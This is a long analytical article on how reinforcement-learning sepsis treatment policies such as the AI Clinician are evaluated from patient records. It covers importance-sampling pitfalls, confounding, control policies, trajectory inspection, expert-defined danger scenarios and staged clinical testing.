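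Here $R(s')$ is the reward for reaching the next state. The two steps repeat until no state's treatment changes. The result is the best possible policy under the model, which may not be the best one for patients.

The researchers evaluated the policy with weighted importance sampling (WIS). Under a deterministic policy, WIS gives a patient's record zero weight once the clinician's treatment differs from the policy's recommendation, so they evaluated a softened version that gives the recommended dose combination 99% of the time and spreads the other 1% over the remaining 24 combinations. They repeated the procedure 500 times on different random selections of patients and kept the policy with the highest bootstrapped 95% lower bound.

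On the Philips data, the AI Clinician's median value was 84.5 (interquartile range 84.3 to 87.7), against 56.9 (54.7 to 58.8) for the clinicians. It recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave. Patients would have been on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%.

### What a value of 84.5 implies

These values are easier to judge as death rates. A full 72-hour record has 18 steps, so 17 rounds of discounting reduce a survivor's reward from 100 to 84.3. Hospital mortality in the Philips data was 16.4%. If every record had 18 steps, the clinicians' value would be 84.3 × (1 − 2 × 0.164), or about 57, which matches the estimate.

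By the same calculation, 84.5 is slightly better than the value of a policy under which every patient survives. With shorter stays, 84.5 is consistent with a few deaths. Even with no discounting, it would correspond to a mortality of about 7.8%, less than half the actual figure.

Komorowski and colleagues wrote that attempts to develop new sepsis treatments over the previous 10 to 15 years had all failed to reduce mortality, and that even a small reduction would save tens of thousands of lives a year. They did not present their own result as a halving of deaths. It is hard to believe that different doses of two familiar treatments would more than halve mortality.

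The spread of the estimates is also suspicious. A quarter of the bootstrap results lie between 84.3 and 84.5, almost exactly the return of one survivor with a full-length record. This could happen if a few surviving patients carried nearly all the weight. The main text reports no effective sample size, so a reader can't check whether it did.

Softening the policy doesn't help much, because it gives the recommended dose a probability of 99% and each other dose only about 0.04%. A stay with a single disagreement therefore counts for about 1/2,400 as much as a similar stay with none.

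In a test described in the methods section, the researchers held the AI policy fixed and estimated the clinicians' behaviour in 500 different ways. The AI policy's lower bound was above the clinicians' upper bound in 66.4% of these comparisons, so it had no clear advantage in the other third.

### Why never treating patients beat the clinicians

Jeter and colleagues began with a figure in the original paper. For each of the 500 models, the developers had also evaluated a "zero-drug" policy that never gives fluids or vasopressors. This policy scored higher than the clinicians in most of the models. Jeter and colleagues concluded that something was wrong with the model or the evaluation.

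In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues explain that WIS estimates the value of a zero-drug policy from only the healthiest patients, so the estimate can't be compared with other policies' values. They argue that the AI Clinician does not benefit from the same bias, because it recommends more vasopressor than clinicians gave. If the bias were strong, they say, the policy would mostly recommend no treatment.

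They are right about the zero-drug policy, but their defence of the AI Clinician doesn't follow. The researchers derived the policy by policy iteration in the transition model and used WIS only afterwards, to choose among finished policies and evaluate the chosen one. A bias in WIS would therefore have little effect on the recommended doses. It could still inflate the policy's estimated value if the patients whose treatment matched its recommendations were less ill than average.

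The obvious check is to compare how ill the patients are before and after weighting. If the weighted group has less organ failure on admission, the AI Clinician's value is based on less sick patients than the clinicians' value is. The reply does not include this comparison.

### Escaping blame in hard cases

Jeter and colleagues also argue that a policy can avoid having deaths counted against it by acting differently from clinicians in difficult cases. Some patients die despite the best possible care. Their deaths lower the estimated value of the clinicians' policy but hardly affect the estimate for a policy that would have treated them differently. As in the never-treat example, a policy that would increase deaths can then appear to reduce them.

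Komorowski and colleagues reply that little can be inferred where two policies differ, whichever policy is right. They add that there is no evidence that the AI policy favours the least sick patients. But their first reply concedes the main point, because if the AI Clinician differs from clinicians mostly in hard cases, the estimate contains almost no information about the patients for whom its advice matters most.

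Jeter and colleagues go too far, however, in claiming that the AI Clinician *learned* to avoid blame in this way. Importance weights played no part in the learning, but they did affect the choice among 500 finished policies, so a policy that happened to differ from clinicians in hard cases would have been more likely to be selected.

### Treatments that at least some clinicians chose

The developers' main safety argument is that the AI Clinician can recommend only treatments that clinicians gave fairly often. Komorowski and colleagues report that in 513 of the 750 states, clinicians had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time.

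This makes bizarre doses less likely than under an unrestricted policy. But in the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, clinicians chose the recommended treatment at most 5% of the time. The reply doesn't include the number of patients who pass through those states.

Even 5% is not much evidence. The training set had 13,666 admissions with an average of 14.4 steps each, according to the reply. That is about 260 steps per state, and 5% of 260 is 13. The model's prediction for a recommended treatment could therefore rest on about 13 observations, and policy iteration tends to select treatments for which those few observations happened to turn out well.

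Finding patients whose treatment matched the policy throughout their stay is even harder. If clinicians choose the recommended treatment 5% of the time at each step, only one patient in 8,000 will receive the recommended treatment at three steps in a row.

### A mortality check that the model could hardly fail

Jeter and colleagues objected that nobody had shown how well the transition model fits the data. In response, Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million stays under the clinicians' policy. The model predicted 22.47% mortality, compared with an actual 22.5%, and an average stay of 14.51 steps, compared with an actual 14.42.

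The agreement looks impressive, but arithmetic almost guarantees it. Let *N* stand for the counts in the records, as before. Averaged over the clinicians' treatment choices, the model's probability of moving from state *s* to state $s'$ is

$$\sum_a \frac{N(s,a)}{N(s)} \cdot \frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s,a)} = \frac{N(s,s')}{N(s)}$$

The treatment drops out of the formula, so the simulation moves patients between states as often as real patients moved. If it starts with the recorded mix of first states and uses the records the model was fitted to, it must reproduce the recorded mortality and average length, apart from random variation and the rare transitions the researchers left out.

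For example, suppose 100 patients share a state. Clinicians give 90 of them a high dose, and 20 die. They give the ten least ill patients a low dose, and one dies. The model predicts 21% mortality under the clinicians, which is correct. It also predicts 10% mortality if everyone gets the low dose. The true figure could be 40%, and the model would still pass the check.

The check therefore validates the model under the clinicians' treatment but not under the AI Clinician's. Other research suggests that this difference matters. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) tested whether adding treatment information improves predictions of changes in sepsis severity, and its preliminary results showed no significant improvement. So a model can predict patients' progress about as well as the data allow while revealing very little about the effect of a different dose.

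### A patient with untreated low blood pressure

The most alarming part of the critique is a plot of one patient's stay. Jeter and colleagues asked for the AI Clinician's code in October 2018. Months later it had not arrived, so they rebuilt the method themselves. Their version differed from the original in several ways.

| | AI Clinician | Replication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients from MIMIC-III | 17,083 admissions for sepsis | 5,366 patients with sepsis who all received both fluids and vasopressors |
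| Time step | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| Mortality | 18.9% | 40% |

The best replicated policy had a value of about 40, compared with 15 to 20 for the clinicians. Jeter and colleagues translate this into mortality of roughly 30% instead of 40%. But between hours 20 and 35 of the plotted stay, the policy recommended no treatment, even though the patient's mean arterial pressure was below the recommended 65 mmHg for much of that time.

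Komorowski and colleagues reply that this is one hand-picked patient, treated by a different model that learned from a small fraction of the original data. They add that the patient's own clinicians had tolerated a pressure of 50 mmHg for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor, which suggests unusual circumstances. They also object to the cohort, because a study that includes only patients who received both drugs can't address the difficult question of whether to start them.

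These are good answers. The plot does not show that the AI Clinician would leave low blood pressure untreated or that the plotted patient would have come to harm. But it is evidence that a policy built by a similar method can have a high estimated value and still recommend treatment that most intensive care doctors would question. The developers published their code in early 2019, so others can now inspect what the original policy recommends for patients with low blood pressure.

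### Short-term rewards and early vasopressors

Jeter and colleagues blame the untreated low blood pressure partly on the reward, which depends only on survival. They would have added short-term rewards, such as one for keeping blood pressure in a normal range.

The developers have the stronger case here. Komorowski and colleagues note that randomised trials found no difference in mortality between different blood pressure targets in sepsis. They also cite trials in which treatments that improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels could worsen survival. An evaluator worried about low blood pressure can still estimate it separately.

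The critics also have the opposite worry, that the AI Clinician might give vasopressors to patients whose blood pressure is already normal, which they regard as plainly harmful. The developers reply that nobody knows the best time to start these drugs, and that most of the recommended doses are low. They cite a randomised trial in which early norepinephrine, a vasopressor, improved control of shock. But control of shock is a short-term measure, so by their own argument the trial provides little evidence about survival. The developers accept that their first model could have learned some incorrect decisions and say that it is not ready for clinical use.

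### Time steps and missing deaths

Jeter and colleagues also object to the four-hour averages, which can hide the fall in blood pressure that prompted a vasopressor. The developers concede that four hours is "quite coarse". Emory University's *Time for an AI checkup* (2026) reports that most sepsis studies of this kind misaligned the timing of patient states and treatments, an error that could lead to over- or undertreatment in nearly half of patient states.

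The 2018 study included one timing check. The researchers delayed slow laboratory results by four hours, since clinicians would not have seen them immediately, and the policy's value barely changed, at 85.1. The check is useful, but it did not test the timing of blood pressure, which responds to vasopressors within minutes.

The exclusions raise another problem. Komorowski and colleagues removed patients from whom clinicians had withdrawn treatment, because the clinicians were no longer trying to prolong survival. They counted treatment as withdrawn if the patient had received vasopressors, the vasopressors had stopped by the end of the recorded period, and the patient died within 24 hours of the end of that period. Every patient removed by this rule had therefore received vasopressors and died, while dying patients to whom clinicians decided not to give vasopressors stayed in the data.

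The effect could be large. Suppose 300 patients receive vasopressors and 100 die, 30 of them after treatment is withdrawn. Excluding those 30 lowers the group's mortality from 33% to 26%, although nobody's care has changed. This would make vasopressors look safer than they are, and the AI Clinician recommends more of them. The researchers applied the same exclusion rule to both databases, so testing on the Philips data would not reveal the error. Repeating the analysis with these patients included would show how much the exclusion matters.

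Jeter and colleagues also questioned the Philips data because they calculated an implausible sepsis rate of 83.5%. In their reply, the developers corrected this to about 10.4%, explaining that the critics had left out some 900,000 patients without suspected infection. The developers had excluded 331 of 459 intensive care units for incomplete records. This exclusion narrows the range of hospitals the result applies to but doesn't bias it in any obvious direction.

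### Did patients do better when their doses matched?

Besides the estimated value, Komorowski and colleagues reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the AI Clinician's recommendations, and rose as doses moved further above or below them. *Precision medicine in sepsis*, a recent review, points out that this association, though observed in real patients, does not show that following the model improves outcomes.

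A policy of never giving vasopressors would probably pass half of the same test. Patients who received none would match the policy perfectly, and they would have the lowest mortality because they were the least ill. Mortality would rise as the dose given moved further from the policy's dose of zero.

Jeter and colleagues noticed that the pattern also differed between the databases. In MIMIC-III, patients who received about 1.2 litres less fluid than recommended had nearly twice the mortality of those whose dose matched the recommendation, while in the Philips data the same shortfall made no apparent difference. The developers attribute this difference partly to the small size of the MIMIC-III test set.

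Komorowski and colleagues also point out a flaw in their own analysis. They averaged the gap between given and recommended doses for each patient, so someone who received a litre more than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match. They published a new version based on absolute differences, which corrects this problem but does not remove the confounding.

### Does any of this show that the policy is harmful?

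To show harm, an evaluator would need good evidence that the AI Clinician's value is below the clinicians' 56.9, and the exchange provides none. If a few survivors dominate the estimate of 84.5, the true value could be 70, 57 or 40.

The usual pattern of confounding can explain only part of the policy's advice. The bias against aggressive treatment that Liu and colleagues found could have led the AI Clinician to recommend less fluid, but it would also have discouraged vasopressors, which the policy recommends more often. The excluded deaths or a real benefit from early, low-dose vasopressors might explain the difference, but we can't distinguish these explanations using these records.

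### Random doses that beat the clinicians

The weakness in the evaluation extends beyond the one policy in dispute. In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested ten policies on the MIMIC-III records of sepsis patients, which they prepared much as the AI Clinician's developers had. Four policies came from reinforcement learning, one imitated clinicians, and five were deliberately naive, including random doses, no drugs and maximum doses. They ran 17,550 evaluations across nine measures, 13 patient groups, three rewards and repeated training runs.

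The table gives some of their results for a reward that deducts points at every step for abnormal vital signs and another point for death. Values closer to zero are better, and the clinicians' actual value was −4.39.

| Policy | WIS | WIS with bootstrap | Doubly robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random doses | −3.84 | −4.40 | −0.35 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −5.76 | −1.55 |
| Maximum doses | −4.62 | −4.81 | −0.19 |
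| Imitation of clinicians | −4.22 | −4.62 | −0.36 |
| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −3.88 | −0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −4.48 | −0.71 |

Under plain WIS, random dosing beats the clinicians, the imitation policy and conservative Q-learning. With the bootstrap, random dosing no longer beats the clinicians. The doubly robust results are worse, since they put every policy far above the clinicians and rank giving everyone maximum doses second in this table. A value of −0.19 for a whole stay can't be right, because the clinicians' patients lost about that much in a single four-hour step.

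The deep Q-network, a standard learning method, has the best value in every column of the table, but it very rarely agrees with clinicians' doses. Its agreement score is 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 for the imitation policy and 0.20 for giving no drugs. The records therefore contain very few patients who were treated as the deep Q-network recommends.

Results depended heavily on the reward. When the reward was survival alone, the learned policies generally scored higher than the naive ones. Luo and colleagues recommend including naive policies in every study as a check on the evaluation method, which takes little extra work. If random doses score higher than the clinicians' doses, a learned policy's higher score is little evidence that it would treat patients better.

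These experiments did not include the AI Clinician itself. They used other learning methods, continuous measurements instead of 750 states, and in-hospital deaths instead of deaths within 90 days. They strengthen the case against trusting the AI Clinician's estimated value but add no evidence about its effect on patients.

### A narrower question about vasopressin

More recent work has avoided some of these problems by addressing a narrower question. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), known as OVISS, examined when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for patients already on norepinephrine. The researchers derived a rule from data on 3,608 patients at five California hospitals, using one-hour steps and modeling only the decision whether to start the drug. They then tested the rule on 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals.

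The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of these patients, while clinicians did so in 31%. It would also have started the drug at lower doses of norepinephrine. The reward combined survival with blood pressure, lactate, organ failure and norepinephrine dose. The researchers estimated the rule's value by WIS, and separately compared deaths between patients whose treatment followed the rule and those whose didn't.

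| Analysis | Result (95% interval) |
| --- | --- |
| WIS advantage over clinicians, validation data | 31 (15 to 52) |
| WIS advantage, held-out patients from the California hospitals | 15 (−48 to 129) |
| Odds ratio for death when treatment followed the rule | 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91) |
| The same odds ratio with a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11) |
| Odds ratio in the Pittsburgh hospitals, adjusted for hospital and unit | 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01) |

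The result for deaths also lost statistical significance with two-hour steps and with equal weights for the parts of the reward. A real but modest benefit could disappear in some analyses, but an evaluator should not treat 0.81 as settled.

Unlike the AI Clinician's developers, Kalimouttou and colleagues estimated each part of the reward separately and examined patients' need for organ support. The rule scored better than clinicians on every part of the reward, including survival. Following it was also associated with less need for kidney replacement therapy and no change in the need for mechanical ventilation. None of these outcomes suggests harm, although the data did not include patients' thinking or daily functioning after discharge.

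The number of matching patients is still small. The rule recommended vasopressin for 8,884 patients in the external data. Clinicians gave it to 2,362 of them, but only 338, fewer than 4% of the 8,884, started it in the recommended hour.

Confounding could also explain the result. The E-value is only 1.46, and about 1.27 for the upper end of the interval. The model did not include the source of the infection or the time taken to control it, and either could plausibly be a confounder of that strength.

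As one check for hidden confounding, the study tested whether following the rule predicted deaths in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered time blocks, and found no significant association. But frailty would raise the risk of death in both, so the study would pass this test whether or not frailty had biased the main result.

Patients who received vasopressin at higher norepinephrine doses or lactate levels died more often. Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, attributes this to how ill they already were, not to the timing of the drug. OVISS adjusted for both measurements, but hourly values may not fully capture how quickly a patient is deteriorating. The Bottom Line's review of the study, *OVISS*, reports that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in mortality. Those trials did not test the OVISS rule, so they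 do not establish its effect.

### From records to the bedside

The AI Clinician's developers have always said that it needs prospective testing, and they have begun that testing. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1* (2022) is the protocol for a passive evaluation. According to Veeva's trial listing, *AI Clinician XP2*, the team showed batches of patient data to off-duty intensive care clinicians, so the system's advice could not affect anyone's care. The next study, XP2, was designed to run the system in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units.

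AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of the registry entry, gives a target enrolment of 64 and a planned completion date of June 2023. It lists the study's status as unknown, with no update since February 2023. Even if all 64 participants were patients, the study would be too small to show whether the AI Clinician raises or lowers mortality, because at a mortality of 20% the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either side.

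## Tests that look for harm directly

A value estimate reduces a whole policy to one number. An auditor can also examine the policy's individual recommendations, the records used to compute the estimate and, later, what happens when clinicians see the recommendations. One popular check of this kind is misleading because even a policy that chooses doses at random can pass it.

### Mortality plotted against distance from the advice

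For each patient, researchers subtract the dose the policy recommended from the dose the patient received, then plot average mortality against this gap. If mortality is lowest at a gap of zero and rises on both sides, the plot forms a U, and patients seem to do best when clinicians give the recommended dose. The AI Clinician's developers published a comparison of this kind.

In 2018, Gottesman and colleagues drew the plot for their own learned sepsis policy and got a clear U-shaped curve for both fluids and vasopressors. They then drew it for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. The curves had the same shape, and for vasopressors the three policies were indistinguishable.

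Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so mortality rises with the dose whatever a policy recommends. Researchers usually divide the non-zero doses into four levels with equal numbers of doses. Most doses are small, so the typical doses in the lower three levels are all close to zero on the plot's axis. Unless a policy recommends the top level, its recommendation is plotted almost as if it were no treatment, and the gap between the recommended and received doses is roughly the dose the patient received.

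In this invented example, vasopressors have no effect on survival. Of 1,000 patients, 600 receive none, and 10% of them die. The other 400 are split evenly among four doses: 0.04, 0.14, 0.30 and 0.80 µg per kg per minute. Mortality in these groups is 15%, 20%, 30% and 50%, only because clinicians give higher doses to sicker patients.

| Policy | Mortality if the dose was within 0.2 of the advice | Mortality if the dose was at least 0.2 above the advice |
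| --- | --- | --- |
| Never treat | 12% | 40% |
| Random dose level | 15% | 43% |

Patients who received much more than the policy recommended died about three times as often as those who received close to the recommended dose. The dose has no effect on survival in this example, but a reader might conclude that either policy would save many lives. The example reproduces only the right-hand side of the U-shaped curve, which is the only side a never-treat policy can have because a dose can't be below zero.

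Dose levels of equal width would reduce the second problem, but nearly all the doses would then fall into the lowest levels, with very few severely ill patients in the higher levels. Gottesman and colleagues advise against such plots and would rather have expert clinicians check whether the policy makes sense.

The same problem affects any study that infers a benefit from agreement with clinicians. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) judges sepsis policies by regressing patients' outcomes on the disagreement between policy and clinician. It reports that its policies were associated with more days free of organ support and faster recovery from shock. A regression can adjust for recorded severity, but not for frailty or anything else missing from the record. Romero-Hernández and Camara's correlations for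 their pain policies have the same weakness. One safeguard would be to repeat the analysis with random-dose and no-treatment policies and check whether they also appear beneficial.

Some studies report agreement with clinicians by itself. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) includes how often a policy chooses the clinician's dose and how much probability it gives that dose. These figures help in judging support, but they don't show whether the policy's departures from the clinician's doses are dangerous. If a policy has an independent 95% chance of agreeing with the clinician at each step, about half of patients with 13-step stays would still receive at least one different dose.

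### Scoring policies that should fail

A better use for random doses and no treatment is as *control policies*, which an auditor scores with the same estimator as the learned policy. Luo and colleagues' random baselines and the never-treat policy's top score under importance sampling show why this matters. A workable protocol has five steps:

1. Before looking at any results, choose the bad controls and ask clinicians to confirm that they are bad. Random doses, no treatment and maximum doses are obvious candidates. A harder test is the learned policy with one dangerous change, such as stopping vasopressors whenever mean arterial pressure falls below 55 mmHg.
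2. Add a policy that imitates clinicians, which should score about as well as they do.
3. Score all of them on the same patients as the learned policy, with the same limits on weights and the same method for calculating intervals.
4. Report each policy's value, interval and effective sample size.
5. Trust the estimator only if every bad control is reliably worse than the clinicians and the imitation policy is not.

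Suppose an auditor gets the following invented results.

| Policy | Estimated survival minus the clinicians', in percentage points (95% interval) |
| --- | --- |
| Learned policy | +5 (1 to 9) |
| Imitation of clinicians | 0 (−3 to 3) |
| Random doses | −9 (−25 to 6) |
| No treatment | +8 (4 to 12) |

The estimator can't establish that random doses are harmful, and it ranks giving no treatment above every other option. The learned policy's 5 points are therefore not evidence of benefit or harm, although the first row alone would support the policy. Because the controls test only the estimator, the auditor still knows almost nothing about the policy.

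An estimator that passes this test can still fail on a subtler policy, since absurd doses are easier to recognise than slightly wrong ones. Hidden confounding can also make the controls misleading. In the earlier frailty example, never treating was the better policy, but confounding made it look worse than always treating. An auditor who used never treating as the bad control would have seen it score badly, as expected, and wrongly trusted the estimator.

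### Inspecting individual trajectories

In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code, using 20,090 intensive care admissions. They looked for cases where the policy's advice or the model's predictions seemed surprising. For each case, they simulated five possible courses under the policy and compared them with the patient's real course and clinical notes. They then checked whether the oddities recurred across the dataset.

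The first test was for unusually aggressive advice. In 15 patient states, clinicians had chosen the recommended treatment at most 1% of the time. Patients in one of these states had mostly normal measurements, and clinicians most often gave them 30 mL of fluid and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 mL and a vasopressor dose of 0.13 µg per kg per minute.

One patient in that state was recovering from heart bypass surgery. Her clinicians had already reduced or stopped both treatments, and she later went home in good condition. The policy would have restarted both at larger doses, which would probably have increased her risk of fluid in the lungs. In two of the five simulations, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving a vasopressor.

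The researchers also looked for outcomes that seemed too good. They chose a patient who had died with pneumonia and advanced lung cancer. He was alive after 90 days in all five simulations, although the policy controlled only fluids and vasopressors, which do not treat cancer.

The wider checks explained some of these oddities. The developers' code cuts stays off after 20 steps and records survival or death as if the stay had ended there. Some patients were still critically ill at step 20, so the model learns that a critically ill patient's stay may end at any moment, even on the first day. In their reply to critics, the developers had compared only the average length of simulated and real stays, which matched closely. Ji and colleagues compared the full distributions and found that the model produced far too many short stays.

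The aggressive doses seem to come from tiny samples. In the bypass patient's state, all six patients who received the recommended treatment survived, while 13 of the 161 who received the usual treatment died. If the true mortality were 8% under both treatments, all six patients would survive about 60% of the time. In the 100 states where clinicians used the recommended treatment least, they used it an average of only 6.4 times per state. The usual treatment included no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the policy recommended a vasopressor in 87 of them.

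The model also simulated patients being discharged while still on vasopressors. This happened in 52.8% of simulated stays that ended in discharge and survival, compared with 4.9% of real ones. Clinicians normally wean patients off these drugs first.

Ji and colleagues followed the published method more closely than Jeter and colleagues did, so Ji's replication is stronger evidence about the original. It gives specific reasons to distrust the AI Clinician's preference for vasopressors, but it doesn't show that more patients would die.

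The search for aggressive advice would miss a policy that withholds necessary treatment, although the search for implausibly good outcomes might catch it. Reviewers also know how the real patient fared, which may influence their judgement. It is even harder to know whether a particular patient would have survived with other treatment. Parbhoo, Joshi and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Generalizing Off-Policy Evaluation From a Causal Perspective For Sequential Decision-Making*, explain that answering this question requires assumptions about the chance factors affecting that patient, while estimating an average over future patients does not.

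### Finding the records that move the estimate

An auditor with limited time can start with the records that matter most to the result. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, measure how much the estimate changes when they remove one record:

$$\tilde I_j = \frac{|\hat V_{-j} - \hat V|}{|\hat V|}$$

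Here $\hat V$ is the original estimate and $\hat V_{-j}$ is the estimate without record *j*. In fitted Q-evaluation, a record is a single *transition*, meaning a state, the treatment given, the reward and the next state. In importance sampling, it is a whole stay, and for the weighted estimate the change is

$$\hat V_{-j} - \hat V = \frac{w_j}{W - w_j}\,(\hat V - G_j)$$

where *W* is the sum of all the weights. If one patient carries two thirds of the weight, removing that patient moves the estimate by twice the difference between the estimate and the patient's return.

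The researchers flag any record that changes the estimate by more than 5%. If no record does, the estimate passes this check. If a flagged record leads to a state where no similar patient received the policy's next treatment, the data are insufficient to evaluate the policy. Otherwise, clinicians decide whether the flagged records are typical or look like errors.

The researchers tested the method in a cancer simulator, where they knew the true value of a policy that gave chemotherapy for 15 months and then stopped. With plenty of data, the method flagged nothing, and the estimate was within 1% of the true value. With less data, it flagged a sequence with no comparable next step, and the error was 38%. In two further tests, a clinician had to judge the flagged transitions. In one, they were typical responses to treatment, and the error was 8%. In the other, they were extreme outliers, and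 the error was 23%.

They then evaluated a policy for treating low blood pressure on 346 real intensive care stays with 6,863 transitions. The policy recommended whatever clinicians most often did for similar patients, and the reward depended on the next blood pressure reading. The method flagged six of these transitions.

One flagged transition changed the estimate by 29%. The patient's blood pressure had apparently plunged, but nobody had treated it. An intensive care specialist saw that the patient was alert, with normal urine output and otherwise stable pressure, and judged the reading to be an error or a harmless brief dip. In another flagged transition, a patient deteriorated suddenly but received fluids only in the next time step, which the specialist attributed to a wrong time stamp. After the researchers corrected these records, neither transition was influential.

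This test can uncover the timing errors that held-out data do not reveal, but only when one record has a large effect. If the same error affects thousands of records, removing one changes almost nothing. In the frailty example, 500 treated patients have equal weight, and removing any one changes estimated survival by at most about 0.2%. The method would flag nothing, even though the estimate ranks a harmful policy first. The researchers warn that evaluations can fail in many ways their method does not cover.

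Which records the test flags also depends on the estimator. On the same simulated data, the most influential stays differed among three versions of importance sampling, so an auditor should repeat the test for each estimate a study relies on. Correcting only the flagged records could bias the result, so if one has a wrong time stamp, it is safer to look for the same error throughout the data.

### Danger scenarios defined by experts

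Another approach is to list treatments that are plainly dangerous for certain patients and count how often the policy recommends them. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) did this for the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. The team, which included three of the AI Clinician's developers, used expert opinion and the literature to define four scenarios. Two use central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, as a rough guide to how much fluid a patient has.

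| Patient's condition | Unsafe treatment | Times the condition occurred | How often clinicians gave the unsafe treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | 29,089 | 54% |
| Mean arterial pressure above 95 mmHg | Maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Mean arterial pressure at most 55 mmHg and central venous pressure at most 5 mmHg | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
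| Mean arterial pressure at least 75 mmHg, central venous pressure at least 15 mmHg and more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 37% |

In three scenarios, the AI Clinician made significantly fewer unsafe recommendations than clinicians made unsafe decisions, but the difference was not significant in the third row of the table. Festor and colleagues then retrained the policy, deducting 30 points from the reward for each unsafe decision in the training data.

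| Decision-maker | Unsafe decisions out of 984,269 | Estimated value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinicians | 21,489 (2.2%) | 0 |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 (2.0%) | 99.5 |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 (1.9%) | 90 |

The retrained policy made 12% fewer unsafe decisions than the clinicians but still made nearly 19,000. Zhao argues that firm clinical prohibitions should not be encoded only as large penalties, because a learning program can trade them against other rewards. A rule that blocks the dangerous dose would prevent this trade-off.

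The estimated values are much harder to believe than the counts. If the reward was still +100 for survival and −100 for death, a value of 99.5 means that almost no patients die, and the clinicians' value of 0 means that about half of theirs do. Mortality in the original AI Clinician study, which used the same database, was about 19%. The values of the original and retrained policies also can't be compared directly, because only the retrained policy loses points for unsafe decisions.

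This test's main strength is that it counts recommendations without predicting what would have happened to any patient, so confounding can't distort the count. Confounding can still affect whether a decision should be labelled "unsafe". Clinicians were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients with less organ failure and lower lactate, who may have been well enough to tolerate it. Festor and colleagues also acknowledge that some dying patients remained in the data despite attempts to exclude them, and that some patients may have needed unusually high blood pressure.

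The scenarios cover only extreme doses and leave out, for example, giving large amounts of fluid to patients with heart failure. They also test the policy only in conditions that patients reached under their own clinicians' care. If a policy gave slightly too little fluid for hours, its patients might reach low blood pressure more often, and the count would not show it. Once a policy has been retrained to avoid the four scenarios, they are no longer an independent test, so an auditor should keep some scenarios secret from the developers.

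### Toxic mimicry

A policy can also learn to cause harm by copying clinicians too closely. Ren and Liao (2026) call this *toxic mimicry* in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*. Their main example is clinicians withdrawing vasopressors when patients move to comfort care. The records don't label this change of goal, so a policy may learn to reduce treatment as patients get sicker. Ren and Liao presented the work at the November 2026 annual symposium of AMIA, a medical informatics association.

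Researchers compared two policies trained on MIMIC-III. MedDT imitates clinicians and takes a patient's earlier doses into account. HCT-RL does not use earlier doses, and its training gives less weight to common treatment choices and penalises high value estimates for unfamiliar ones. The researchers altered patients' recorded measurements and observed how each policy's recommendations changed.

| Test | MedDT | HCT-RL |
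| --- | --- | --- |
| Error in reproducing clinicians' doses | 0.0098 | 0.0742 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation value | 65.29 ± 1.10 | 63.43 ± 0.84 |
| Change in dose after random noise in creatinine, a kidney measurement | 0.060 | 0.032 |
| Rank correlation between lactate and treatment intensity | −0.67 | +1.00 |
| Stronger response to low blood pressure when heart rate and lactate also worsen | Almost none | Yes |

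MedDT looks better in the first two rows and worse in the rest. The lactate test is the most direct check for toxic mimicry. Lactate rises in septic shock, and guidelines recommend using it to guide treatment. Ren and Liao set lactate to 15 levels from low to very high and left everything else unchanged. HCT-RL increased treatment by about 10% over this range. MedDT reduced treatment by about 15% at moderate to high lactate levels, though treatment partly recovered at the highest levels. The abstract describes this as a fall in vasopressor dose, but the test combines fluids and vasopressors in one number.

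On MIMIC-IV, without retraining, MedDT recommended *less* vasopressor when heart rate and lactate worsened along with blood pressure than when blood pressure fell alone.

The abstract says that fitted Q-evaluation assesses only imitation, although the paper's methods section correctly defines it as an estimate of value. The two policies' values are also close, and their margins overlap. The result still shows that a value estimate can favour a policy that responds the wrong way to a warning sign. It is less clear that comfort care is the cause, because the data have no labels to confirm it.

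Ren and Liao describe their tests as a safety screen. A policy that passes may still not improve outcomes. The tests assume that one measurement can change while the others stay fixed, which may produce combinations of values that no real patient could have. The tests cover two policies, and the lactate and blood pressure results come from a single training run of each policy.

### From silent running to randomised trials

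None of these tests involves observing patients treated under the policy. Zhao recommends moving towards doing so in stages, because records can't show how staff respond to alerts, how a system fails in use or how the policy itself changes care.

In a silent deployment, the policy runs on current patients, but the clinicians treating them never see its advice. This can expose late laboratory results, missing measurements and faulty connections to hospital software, which a cleaned dataset can hide. Auditors can also count the dangerous recommendations and ask clinicians about them before anyone knows the outcome. But silent deployment can't show whether the advice would harm patients, because nobody is treated based on it.

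Researchers can study how clinicians use AI advice before it reaches the ward. The University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022) describes plans to test how far clinicians trust the AI Clinician, and why, in a realistic simulated intensive care unit where a dangerous recommendation can't hurt anyone. In a randomised experiment with 228 critical care physicians and six written cases, Sivaraman and colleagues found that AI information moved physicians' decisions towards the AI's advice without significantly changing the quality of those decisions. Physicians improved on poor advice more easily when they saw it directly, with fewer options.

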